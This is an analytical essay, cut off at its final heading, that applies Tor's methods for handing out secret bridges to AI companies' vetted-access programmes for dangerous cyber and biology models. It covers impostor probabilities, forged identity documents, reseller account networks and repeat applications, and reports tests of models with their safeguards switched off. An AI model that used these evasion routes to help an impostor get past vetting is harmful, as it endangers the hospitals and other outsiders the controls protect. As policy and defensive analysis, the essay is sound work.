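# Vetted access to dangerous AI capabilities: what Tor's methods for handing out secret bridges can teach

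## Secret bridges and restricted AI capabilities: the background

Vetted access is the practice of giving approved users a capability that could do serious harm, while withholding it from everyone else. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic adopted it for their strongest models in computer security, and OpenAI did the same in biology. Its weak point is that an attacker can apply as a researcher. The Tor Project, the non-profit behind the Tor anonymity network, has worked on a closely related problem since the 2000s. It gives secret addresses to people who live under internet censorship, and some who ask for them work for the censor. The two fields developed separately, so any lesson carried from one to the other is an inference that needs its own argument.

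### Tor, censors and bridges

Tor is free software that sends a user's internet traffic through a chain of relays, computers that volunteers run around the world. It wraps the traffic in several layers of encryption, and each relay removes one. Each relay can identify only the machines directly before and after it, so no single relay can link a user to the website they visit.

Tor's creators built it for anonymity, but many people use it to get around blocks. Someone whose government blocks Wikipedia can read it through Tor, because the local network carries only an encrypted connection to a relay. The censor is whoever controls that network, usually a government acting through internet providers. *Design of a blocking-resistant anonymity system*, by two of Tor's creators, Dingledine and Mathewson, describes censors with limited aims. They want to stop the popular tools and look as if they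 are in control, but they do not try to close every gap, and they want a working internet for economic reasons. This makes low-effort methods attractive, above all a firewall rule that drops all traffic to a listed address.

Such a rule can easily block Tor's ordinary relays. The network publishes a list of them because every user's software needs it to build a chain, and a censor can download the same list and block every address on it. When Dingledine and Mathewson wrote, the list had a few thousand addresses.

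Tor's remedy was the bridge, a relay that it leaves off the public list. A user who knows the address of one working bridge can reach the rest of the network through it. The address must stay secret, because a censor who learns it can add one firewall rule and cut off everyone behind that firewall who relied on the bridge. This is called a blocking event, and it is the first outward sign that the address has leaked. A bridge that China blocks may still work in Thailand, because censors in different countries learn addresses at different speeds.

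Somebody still has to tell users the bridges' addresses. A service called a distributor decides which users receive which bridges. Dingledine and Mathewson called this task discovery and treated it as separate from carrying traffic. They were much less confident about discovery, offering a set of partial methods and admitting that they had "no magic bullet".

### Insider attacks and Sybil accounts

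Discovery is hard because the distributor deals with strangers. A censor's employee can ask for a bridge in the same way as a dissident, and will receive a working address. This kind of insider attack only requires posing as a user, not breaking encryption or studying traffic. Dingledine and Mathewson made a related point about Infranet, an earlier system that hid censored pages inside ordinary-looking web traffic. They argued that even an excellent disguise is useless if a censor can learn the relay addresses in the same way as users.

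An impostor who learns one address does little damage, but an adversary can create many accounts that pose as separate people, called Sybil accounts, and collect addresses through each of them. One older design, for an anonymity network called JAP, made each requester solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. This slows down a script but does much less against a government that can pay staff to solve puzzles all day. Dingledine and Mathewson pointed out that JAP's designers did not examine that case in depth.

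Tor's designers proposed dividing the bridges into pools, initially eight, each with a different distribution method. Each method would require requesters to have something scarce, such as internet addresses in many different places. An adversary with plenty of one resource might then obtain all the bridges in one pool but not those in the others. The designers also expected insider attacks to become a serious risk only after the system was successful enough to attract attention.

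### From BridgeDB to Lox

BridgeDB, Tor's long-serving distributor, applied this approach through three channels: email, a website, and moat, which is built into Tor's browser and disguises the request as traffic to a large cloud service. A developer listed faults in all three in the Tor Project's *Implement the Salmon bridge distribution mechanism*. Censors had blocked the website in most of the places that mattered, and its CAPTCHA kept out people more effectively than it kept out bots. The email channel accepted only certain providers, and a crawler could easily harvest its bridges. Tor has since replaced BridgeDB with rdsys, which its developers actively maintain; the Tor Project's *Anti-censorship team meeting notes, 2026-08-27* (2026) record a new release that month.

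Academic researchers proposed distributors that base access to new bridges on what happened to earlier ones. Proximax, by McCoy, Morales and Levchenko (2011), lets registered users pass addresses on to their own contacts and favours the channels whose bridges get the most use before being blocked. In rBridge, by Wang and colleagues (2013), users earn credits while their bridges stay unblocked and spend them on new bridges. Salmon, by Douglas and colleagues (2016), moves users up or down trust levels and groups trusted users together, away from newcomers. Hyphae, by Lovecruft and de Valence (2017), reworks the ideas of rBridge with anonymous credentials, cryptographic tokens that prove facts about their holders without revealing their identities. Lox, by Tulloch and Goldberg (2023), does something similar for Salmon. It keeps each user's record in a credential on the user's own device, so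 the distributor doesn't need to store who knows which bridge. The last four are reputation systems, in which users gain or lose access depending on their record.

Of these systems, only BridgeDB and rdsys have supplied Tor bridges to the general public as a regular service. Proximax, rBridge, Salmon and Hyphae exist only as papers or prototypes. A Tor developer proposed a prototype of Salmon, but later work went into Lox.

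Lox has come closest to real use but has not reached it. In Tor Project's *bridges for Lox*, the developers asked relay operators for ten new bridges for a test release. The early trial version described in Tor Project's *Lox integration* could only request an open invitation. In Tor Project's *Bug 43096*, a developer described his or her later draft of the browser code as an untested starting point. By late August 2026, according to Tor Project meeting notes, Lox was running on a test server, where it kept filling up the disk, and a developer still had to review the browser integration "as time allows". The team had not yet automated the replacement of cryptographic keys, added trusted invitations to the browser, or decided how the browser should call Lox's code.

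More basically, a reputation system has to detect blocking before it can react to it. Tor had no robust way of knowing that a bridge was blocked, according to the developers' notes in *Troll Patrol extension to Lox*, a modified copy of the Lox software. The August notes list work on detection as a current project.

Anyone borrowing from these designs should know that experience with real censors comes from the simple distributors. Researchers have studied the sophisticated distributors mostly through analysis and simulation, where they decide how the censor behaves.

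### Why AI companies vet their users

AI companies ordinarily defend against misuse in two ways. They train the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, and they run safeguard classifiers, which are automated filters that flag or stop dangerous requests. Both defences work best when the danger is visible in the request itself, but in much security work it isn't. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A maintainer who wants to patch a program could type this, and so could a thief who has copied someone else's program and wants to exploit it. A good answer would give both of them the same list of flaws. The two cases differ only in who is asking and why, which a filter can't determine from the text.

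Work of this sort is dual-use, meaning that it serves defence or research but could also serve an attack. If a company knows nothing about its users, a strict filter obstructs defenders and a loose one helps attackers. Many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Biologists have a similar complaint, and OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

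In a vetted-access programme, an AI company decides whether to allow a request partly by who is making it. The company checks who applicants are and what they do, then loosens its classifiers for those it approves or lets them use a model that the public can't. Some prohibitions still apply to everyone. Anthropic's cyber programme forbids extortion and denial-of-service attacks at every level, and OpenAI's models block answers associated with weaponisation even for approved life scientists.

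Vetting also gives impostors a reason to pose as legitimate applicants. OpenAI writes on its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse and also relies on its other safeguards.

How much an impostor might gain depends on which capabilities the safeguards block, and by the end of 2026 these were substantial. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's flagship models and tested them against a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and both models compromised it. Approved users do not necessarily get a model with these safeguards switched off, so the test shows the upper limit of what looser safeguards could release.

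### The programmes of 2026

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it wanted to give defenders the strongest security capabilities before comparable models became widely available elsewhere. It also offered $10 million in usage credits for defensive work and an invitation-only route for researchers who needed even more permissive models.

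In May, OpenAI introduced Daybreak, a broader initiative that builds on the pilot. Turner (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* that it also aims to help developers write secure software from the start. The name now covers the whole scheme, including the application form. On 10 August, OpenAI split Daybreak into two levels. Daybreak Blue covers a broad range of defensive work. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specifically for security, for narrower tasks such as penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system with its owner's permission.

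Accounts of Blue differ about its safeguards, which matters for judging the risk. Axios described it as the general model GPT-5.6 Sol "without its system-level cyber guardrails", while OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) refers to safeguards "tailored to authorized defensive security work". OpenAI's wording would allow for a good deal of filtering, and Axios's for little.

OpenAI then widened the scheme quickly. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner arrangement in which security firms and consultancies use the models on behalf of customers, who get no direct access. In September the company committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). On 5 November it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the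 scope a researcher sets. Later that month, its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reported that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, tokens being the word fragments that models read and write.

In biology, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a research model for drug discovery and related work, on 16 April 2026 and restricted it to vetted organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind* named Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first. OpenAI took the model out of preview on 11 September and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide, still through trusted access, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Selected institutions get less restricted versions of OpenAI's services through a separate scheme, the Special Access Program.

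Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In early April 2026, its Project Glasswing gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for flaws. The company considered the model too capable at hacking for general release. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity and that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many of the new organisations supply power, water, healthcare or communications.

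People outside that circle can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. It had a single level of access until 6 October 2026, when Anthropic announced three tiers. Defense Access is for security teams, individual researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software. Red Team Access is for organisations that mainly carry out authorised attacks. Specialized Access is for the few organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud services can also apply.

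A company can get to know 50 partners individually, but Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. At that scale, it will have to judge most applicants without knowing them, using forms, documents and behaviour. Tor's distributors have always had to judge strangers, usually with less information about them.

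## Working out what one impostor can cost

Every large vetted-access programme will approve some people it should have refused. How strict it needs to be depends on how much harm one of them can do. Programmes for AI models and for Tor bridges both have trouble with impostors, but the harm one impostor can do differs more between them than that similarity suggests.

### Salmon's statement of the problem

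Douglas, Rorshach and colleagues (2016), in *Salmon*, describe the distributor's problem in general terms before applying it to censorship. The owner of sensitive information wants to share it with a large group, made up mostly of strangers, that includes an adversary's agents. The adversary can use the information to do damage, so it tries to learn as much of it as it can. Once it does the damage, the owner knows that the information leaked, but not who leaked it.

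In Salmon, the information is the address of a proxy server, which does much the same job as a bridge, and the damage is that the censor blocks the server. Douglas and colleagues conclude that no perfect solution exists for a system open to the public. A censor's agents can behave exactly like honest users until the censor blocks a server, and by then it is too late to protect that server.

After a block, the distributor can't tell who leaked the address, so it divides the suspicion equally among everyone who knew it. If n people knew the address, Salmon gives each of them a probability of (n−1)/n of being innocent. With ten people to a server, that is 90%. Salmon multiplies these probabilities over successive blocks and bans anyone whose probability of guilt passes one third. A user whose groups always had the full ten people is banned at the fourth block, when the probability of innocence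 falls to 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Some of the people Salmon bans are honest users who shared servers with impostors.

Douglas and colleagues add that careful distribution is worthwhile only if the censor has to obtain addresses the same way users do. A censor that can recognise proxy traffic on the network has no reason to infiltrate the distribution system. Likewise, vetting access to an AI model achieves little if an attacker can get a similar model elsewhere, for instance by downloading an open one. AISI found in 2026 that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

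### How AI access differs

The first half of Salmon's statement fits AI access well. The users are mostly strangers, and a patient impostor can do months of ordinary defensive work before misusing anything, so no screening process can guarantee a group free of impostors. The second half, about the damage and what it reveals, fits much less well.

A censor who blocks a bridge harms the bridge's own users, whom the distributor took the risk to help. An impostor who misuses an AI model may instead harm outsiders, such as a hospital that never applied for access and had no say in how many impostors the programme would tolerate.

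The harm an impostor can do also depends on whether anyone notices. Salmon's central server can test a proxy from outside the censoring country. If the server can reach the proxy but the user can't, the censor is blocking it. Tor's developers have still struggled to detect blocking reliably, and Douglas and colleagues admit that any steady rate of false alarms would eventually ban every honest user. An AI company has no comparable test. If an approved user finds a flaw in a hospital's software and keeps quiet about it, nothing visible happens. If the user later breaks in, the hospital may discover an intruder, but the break-in itself doesn't show whether a model found the flaw, or which one.

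Waiting is also worse for a censor than for an impostor in an AI programme. While a censor leaves a proxy alone, its citizens can read what they like. Douglas and colleagues argue that if a censor must hold back for more than six months to build up its agents, the proxy system has already succeeded. The impostor gives up much less by behaving well, because the access stays useful throughout. Delay still helps cyber defenders, who can fix flaws in the meantime.

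The AI company does have one large advantage, because it can keep control of its model after granting access. A distributor can't take back an address, and Salmon treats everyone who ever received one as knowing it for good. An AI model usually stays on the company's own computers, and customers send requests to it through an application programming interface (API). *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, bases much of its scheme on this control. Through an API, a developer can monitor how people use a tool and keep its safeguards in place. If the developer publishes the whole model, users can remove the safeguards and the developer can never retract it. The framework therefore accepts lighter checks on API users than on people who download the same tool. A government can also order a company to cut off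 access. In 2026, the US issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A similar order wouldn't work for a list of addresses that thousands of people had already copied.

But control has limits. After a company cuts off an account, the user can still use a working exploit they saved last week. And a company that can see every request may still not understand what it sees. In its peak month, a single customer, NATO, averaged more than 100,000 tokens a second on OpenAI's models.

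The bridge distributor learns that someone did harm but has to guess who, whereas the AI company can keep a record of what each account asked for but may never learn that anyone did harm.

A blocked Salmon server is also easier to repair than the damage from a cyberattack. The volunteer who runs the server can usually bring it back by changing its internet address. Douglas and colleagues expect that even after a mass block, most servers would be out for only a day or two. A company can restore its systems after a cyberattack, but that doesn't make stolen records secret again or bring back a patient who died because a hospital's systems were down.

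The last and probably most important difference is that bridges are separate from one another, while approved AI users share the same model. Salmon gives a user one server at a time. In full groups, an agent can get about four servers blocked before Salmon bans the account, so ten agents can expose at most 40. A censor that wants to do more damage needs more agents, which is why distributors worry so much about Sybil accounts. With an AI model, the first impostor gets the whole capability. A second account mainly allows more use and serves as a spare if the company closes the first.

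Tiers such as Daybreak's are a partial exception, but access within a tier is not separated the way Tor's bridges are, unless the company also restricts what each customer may do with the model.

### The chance of at least one impostor

These differences change what counts as success. Douglas and colleagues write that a censor able to block only 10 of 1,000 servers "has certainly not accomplished much", and they judge Salmon by how many users still have a working server after an attack. In one simulation, 500 of 10,000 users worked for the censor. With ten users per server, the attack cut off 22% of users, compared with 69% under the older rBridge design. By the field's standards, keeping nearly four fifths of users connected despite hundreds of censor agents is a good result.

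Now suppose that a single success would be a disaster. The average loss matters less, and the figure to watch is the chance that at least one impostor is inside. Let f be the probability that any one approved user is an impostor, and N the number of approved users. If the cases are independent, the chance that a given user is honest is 1 − f, and the chance that all of them are is (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one impostor is therefore

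1 − (1 − f)^N.

With f at 0.1% and N at 1,000, this comes to about 63%. A screening process that is correct, on average, for 999 of every 1,000 users it approves would still probably have let in at least one impostor.

A value of 0.1% is not especially pessimistic. If 1% of applicants are impostors, and the checks catch nine in ten of them while approving every honest applicant, about 0.1% of the approved group will be impostors. Nobody outside the companies knows the true figure, and the companies may not know it either. The table holds f at 0.1% to show the effect of the group's size alone. The last column gives the value of f that would keep the chance of any impostor to 1%.

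| Approved users | Expected impostors | Chance of at least one | f needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 5% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | over 99.99% | 1 in 10 million |

The first two rows match the size of Project Glasswing before and after its June expansion. Anthropic chose those partners itself, so their true f is probably far below 0.1%. The bottom row is the low end of the demand Anthropic expects for advanced cyber tools. No plausible screening process will be wrong only once in ten million approvals, so anyone running a programme of that size has to assume that some of its members are impostors.

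The formula ignores the fact that real impostors are not independent of one another. If a criminal group finds a forged document that passes the checks, it will use that document again, and if no group finds one, there may be no impostors at all. For the same average f, this clustering makes it more likely that a programme has no impostors, but it also means that a breach lets in several at once.

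The other omission, which matters more in practice, is that an impostor who gets in may still fail. The company's filters may refuse the worst requests, its monitoring may catch the account, or the attacker may lack the skill to finish the job. Let q be the chance that an impostor, once approved, causes the disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − (1 − fq)^N. If q is 10%, the 63% in the example falls to just under 10%. A tenfold improvement in screening would have the same effect. The company can lower q because it still controls the model after approving a user, whereas a bridge distributor has almost no influence over q once it has given out an address.

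Bridge distribution is therefore a sound way to think about AI misuse when each incident does limited and repairable harm, but its standard of success is wrong when one incident could be catastrophic. Cyber and biology differ in how severe and repairable the harm from one incident can be.

### Cyber: many users and harm that is often repairable

The best recent evidence on what a cyber impostor could gain comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is a cyber range, or simulated company network, on which AISI tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards off. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra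 solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

As recently as April, the strongest model in AISI's tests was Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a much easier range, a small and weakly defended network, in 3 of 10 attempts. On Zero Energy, AISI saw the Astra models test hypotheses and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. It said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical". OpenAI applies that label to a model that can, without human help, either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

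The attacks were also cheap. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, $10,000 would pay for nearly 60 attempts. Cost would hardly limit an impostor who had the model in this form, so the main obstacles would be the approval process and the safeguards.

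The attacker had other advantages besides the missing safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert staff would be harder to break into, so results from the range are a poor guide to how often an impostor would succeed.

The record from autumn 2026 suggests that an impostor's attacks could go unnoticed for weeks or months, since even a nationwide trend took that long to notice. On 22 September Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers were issuing record numbers of fixes but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Little had changed by early November. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026,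 *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency had taken about two months to see the rise clearly enough to announce it, and a count of incidents doesn't identify anyone's account.

Those attacks are not evidence that impostors had entered the vetted programmes. The NCSC attributed them largely to freely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of API access, and said that none of the weaknesses involved was new. Resellers should still concern anyone running a programme, because they give model access to people the provider never checked. An approved customer who resold access would do the same, so f has to include honest-looking customers who later sell or lose their accounts, as well as those who lied on the form.

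Much of the damage in cyber can be repaired, at least in the sense that someone can fix the flaw. In a speech, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). The same models help with this work. Anthropic's partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, though the company says that finding flaws is now so easy that checking, disclosing and fixing them has become the bottleneck.

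Broad access therefore helps defenders, and turning away an honest maintainer leaves some flaws in place for attackers. For ordinary defensive work, it seems right to follow the bridge designers in accepting that some impostors will get in, limiting what each can do, and judging the programme by its total effect.

The attitude is harder to defend for the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic estimates that for most Glasswing partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote in June that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. If that is still true, q for a skilled impostor may be high. Programmes with several levels can admit a large group at the lower level and keep the group at the highest small enough for the company to know each member. The level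 should depend on the worst thing the capability could do, and the category "cyber" is too broad to determine that.

### Biology: fewer users and harm that may be permanent

In biology the evidence is thinner. Carter and Butchello's assessment, published in January 2026, is a framework for judging tools, but they did not test any. It covers AI tools trained on biological data, such as models that design proteins or predict the properties of a virus, and sorts them into four levels of risk. A tool that predicts whether two proteins will interact belongs at the lowest level, and anyone may have it. A model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on how different variants behave belongs at the highest. Even to use it through an API, people would have to be identifiable and legitimate and have a reason to need it. To download it, they would need a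 specific project that depends on it.

Carter and Butchello say that the field has no established best practice for measuring these capabilities or assigning the levels. Well-resourced developers have assessed their own tools, but their methods are "ad hoc" and hard to apply to anyone else's. So a biology programme has to rely much more than a cyber programme on expert judgement about what an impostor would gain. A cyber programme can start from a figure such as 12 successes in 12 runs.

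That judgement has to cover more than the model. Carter and Butchello define the risk of misuse by both what a tool can do and how likely somebody is to succeed in causing harm with it, which is close to the distinction between capability and q. A biological design is only a file, and an impostor would still need materials, skill and time to make something harmful from it. Companies that sell synthetic DNA also run their own checks on customers who order sequences resembling those of pathogens. These obstacles should make q lower than in cyber, where a model can both write an attack and carry it out.

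The same steps probably make the harm slower to appear. An impostor could obtain a design, stop using the model and work in a laboratory for months without giving the AI company any further sign. The first evidence might be an outbreak. By then, closing the account would be useless, and a software update could not stop a pathogen that spreads between people. Vaccines and treatments could limit further harm but not undo the harm already done.

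For this kind of risk, the right measure is the chance of at least one success, and N is the easiest factor to control. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at the two higher risk levels than at the lower ones, and requiring a specific project would reduce N further. But even a small programme can be unsafe. With 200 approved institutions and f at 0.1%, the chance of at least one impostor is 18%. Reducing f to 0.01% lowers that chance to 2%, which is still high if the impostor would have a good chance of causing an epidemic, and tolerable only if the remaining obstacles are very hard to overcome.

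Keeping N small also puts lives at risk. Carter and Butchello give the example of tools that predict how deadly a new virus is or how easily it spreads. These tools could help someone design a worse variant, but they also guide vaccine development, and many of the scientists who need them in a pandemic may not have been vetted in advance.

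## Screening applicants

The number of impostors among a programme's approved users depends heavily on the checks at entry. These checks can stop a single adversary from holding many accounts, and they can establish that an applicant really is the researcher or security tester they claim to be. A check can do one of these well and the other badly. Asking for a passport, for example, makes it harder to open a hundred accounts, but a spy posing as a researcher can also present one.

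Tor's distributors have mainly tried to stop one person from requesting bridges under many identities. They don't check who users are, partly because a list of dissidents' names would be dangerous to keep and partly because most dissidents have no credentials to show. AI companies have to care more about whether an application is true, because an impostor needs only one approved account to get the whole capability.

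### Addresses, email accounts and puzzles

Tor's early distributors gave each requester a few bridges through a website or by email, and treated each internet (IP) address or Gmail account as one person. *Ten ways to discover Tor bridges* (Dingledine, 2011) reports that China broke the web channel in September 2009, by posing as enough users from enough different blocks of addresses, and the Gmail channel in March 2010. *rBridge* (Wang, Lin and colleagues) says the Chinese government could enumerate all the bridges given out in these ways in under a month. Since China broke the two channels six months apart, that figure is presumably the time each one took once China tried.

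In October 2011 Tor was giving out 176 bridges through the web and 201 through Gmail, and kept 165 for other routes such as social networks. Dingledine thought that having so few bridges made them easy for China to block, but he didn't think that adding more would be enough. Tor needed strategies that "require attackers to do more or harder work than legitimate users". This is a good standard for any entry check, and limits by IP address or email account don't meet it. An honest user has one or two IP addresses, while a government that runs the national firewall can use any address behind it. A censor's employee can also open another email account about as quickly as anyone else.

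Computational puzzles were an attempt to make each request require computing effort. In *Thwarting Web Censorship with Untrusted Messenger Discovery*, Feamster, Balazinska and colleagues proposed making a user's computer solve a puzzle before it could learn the addresses of its proxies, for example by finding the missing part of an encryption key through trial and error. A censor could do the same, but would have to solve a great many puzzles.

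To work out how many, they assumed that each solved puzzle reveals one proxy at random out of a total of P. At first almost every puzzle reveals a new proxy, but later ones increasingly repeat what the censor already has. If the censor knows n proxies, the chance that the next one is new is (P − n)/P, so finding one more takes P/(P − n) puzzles on average. Adding up these terms, the number of puzzles needed to expose a fraction x of the proxies is roughly

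P × ln(1/(1 − x)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 100,000 proxies, exposing half takes about 70,000 puzzles, and exposing 95% takes about 300,000.

Feamster and colleagues calculated that if each puzzle took a day, a censor with one computer would need almost 200 years to find half the proxies, which they found encouraging. A government with 10,000 computers would find half in a week and 95% in a month. Wang and colleagues, who cite the 95% figure, doubted that the scheme could withstand an adversary with a lot of computing power.

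By Dingledine's standard, the result is weaker still. An attacker who solves 300,000 puzzles to find 95,000 proxies solves only about three per proxy, while an honest user has to solve one and may be doing so on an old laptop. A puzzle hard enough to hinder a government would drive away most of the people it was meant to protect.

CAPTCHAs did no better at keeping censors out. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, Nasr and colleagues (2019) attributed the failure of Tor's email and CAPTCHA checks to censors who could create many accounts and pay people to solve the puzzles. Tor began moving away from CAPTCHAs when it adopted rdsys. In *Making new connections*, the Tor developers meskio and pavel (2024) called them "increasingly ineffective" and pointed out that some people with disabilities cannot solve them.

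### Account history

A better check uses something that honest people already have and an adversary can't produce on demand. Salmon asked new users to prove that they owned a Facebook account created before 2015, and accepted each account only once. Longtime Facebook users could do this with a single post. A censor couldn't backdate a new account, though it could use any it had created before 2015.

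Douglas and colleagues did not expect the check to work everywhere. Iran was already using realistic fake profiles to befriend its citizens. China employed so many censors that even one account each might overwhelm a system with hundreds or thousands of servers. If that happened, they would close Facebook registration and admit new users only on the recommendation of existing ones. Their trial had about a dozen users in Iran and China, too few to show how the check would perform under attack.

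The damage a weak entry check does depends on who is applying. Dingledine analyzed this for Salmon in a Tor Project mailing-list reply to a message of May 2020. When nobody is attacking, the quality of the check hardly matters. But if an attacker can supply most of the newcomers, real ones are grouped with impostors, get poor service and leave, which makes it easier for the attacker to stay in the majority. The attacker has to keep this up, because any bridge given only to honest users will keep working.

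Lox does not require an account check. *Lox* (Tulloch and Goldberg, 2023) argues that a state could easily create fake Facebook accounts, and that relying on any central body to verify people harms some users more than others and makes the most vulnerable distrustful. Anyone can ask for an open invitation to Lox, but it provides only one bridge. Tulloch and Goldberg accept that censors will get in this way, and rely on the reputation system to limit the damage.

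Lox's designers left open how a distributor should hand out invitations, and noted that it could check accounts at that point without linking them to what users do later. Tor has in effect done this. Tor Project's *Bridge distribution mechanisms* tells people who want to try Lox to request an invitation from a bot on the messaging service Telegram.

The Telegram bot also provides the best field evidence that account history helps. Tor used the bot, which distinguishes old accounts from new ones, to distribute bridges in Russia. In Tor Project's *webtunnel bridges for the telegram distributor*, from July 2025, a developer wrote that the bot had been "fairly resistant" to the Russian censor's attempts to enumerate its bridges. This is one developer's impression of one censor, without figures. Still, the Telegram check was still useful, whereas limits by IP address and Gmail account had failed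 against China within a few years of being introduced.

### Fraudulent accounts at AI companies

An AI company can ask applicants for much more than Tor can, including a payment card, a phone number and an identity document. Even so, Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said they were using Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation.

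A larger case followed in June, when Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, in a letter to US senators, of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) puts the number of fraudulent accounts at more than 25,000. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Euronext, 2026) puts it at "almost 25,000" and adds that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

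That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. Many programmers use a model that much. A daily limit low enough to stop the campaign would also have restricted ordinary customers, so the company needed to notice that the accounts were connected.

Banning the accounts one at a time doesn't help much either. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers who spread their traffic over large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

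Identity checks make the accounts more expensive but have not ended the trade in them. Uren, drawing on Zilan Qian's profile of it, describes intermediaries who supply customers in China with foreign phone numbers, means of payment and forged identity documents. When forgeries fail, agents recruit real people in low-income countries to complete the verification in person. The face and document are then genuine, but the company cannot tell whether that person will use the account. Buyers still pay as much as 70% to 90% less than Anthropic's official prices, although some sellers offer these prices by secretly substituting a cheaper model.

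All of these accounts were for ordinary access. Distillation takes many accounts because it requires a huge volume of answers, whereas an impostor in a vetted-access programme needs only one. Duplicate applications still matter there, because an adversary who can apply under many names gets many attempts to pass the screening.

Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which is reasonable for an honest tester who forgot a document. But if reviewers catch 90% of impostors on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, an impostor who applies ten times has a 65% chance of getting in (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Ten weekly attempts take about two months. Anthropic can look harder at repeat applicants if it recognises them. If an adversary keeps applying under new names, Anthropic has to detect that the names belong to the same adversary, much as it does with a reseller's network.

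### What Anthropic asks of cyber applicants

Applicants to the Cyber Verification Program must describe their security work and verify their identity. Individuals need a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying for an organisation needs the same and must also give its legal name, address and business registration number. Each organisation may submit only one application.

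This is most of what Defense Access, the lowest tier, requires. An organisation must also state that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys, the passwords its software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 the requirements are stricter, and long-lived keys are no longer allowed. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, so its reviewers can't be investigating most applicants in much depth.

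Red Team Access is open only to organisations, and here the company wants proof of professional standing. What counts depends on the applicant:

- An established testing firm needs one item from a list of four: authority to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws; full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association; a recent CVE credit, meaning public acknowledgement for finding a flaw; or a recognised accreditation for testing.
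- A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a client reference or a redacted contract or test report from the past 12 months.
- A company's in-house team must document the company's security programme, for instance with an independent audit certificate, and name the team's leader. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and give some evidence of the team's skill or past work.

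All of them must state that they carry out background checks and control the devices their testers use. Meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government. Applicants have to show they are authorised to test systems such as power grids, and explain which activities they can't carry out with Red Team Access.

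OpenAI publishes less about its requirements. Its Daybreak form asks for identification and a professional use case, and OpenAI expects applicants to answer further questions before and after it grants access.

### What a front company could obtain

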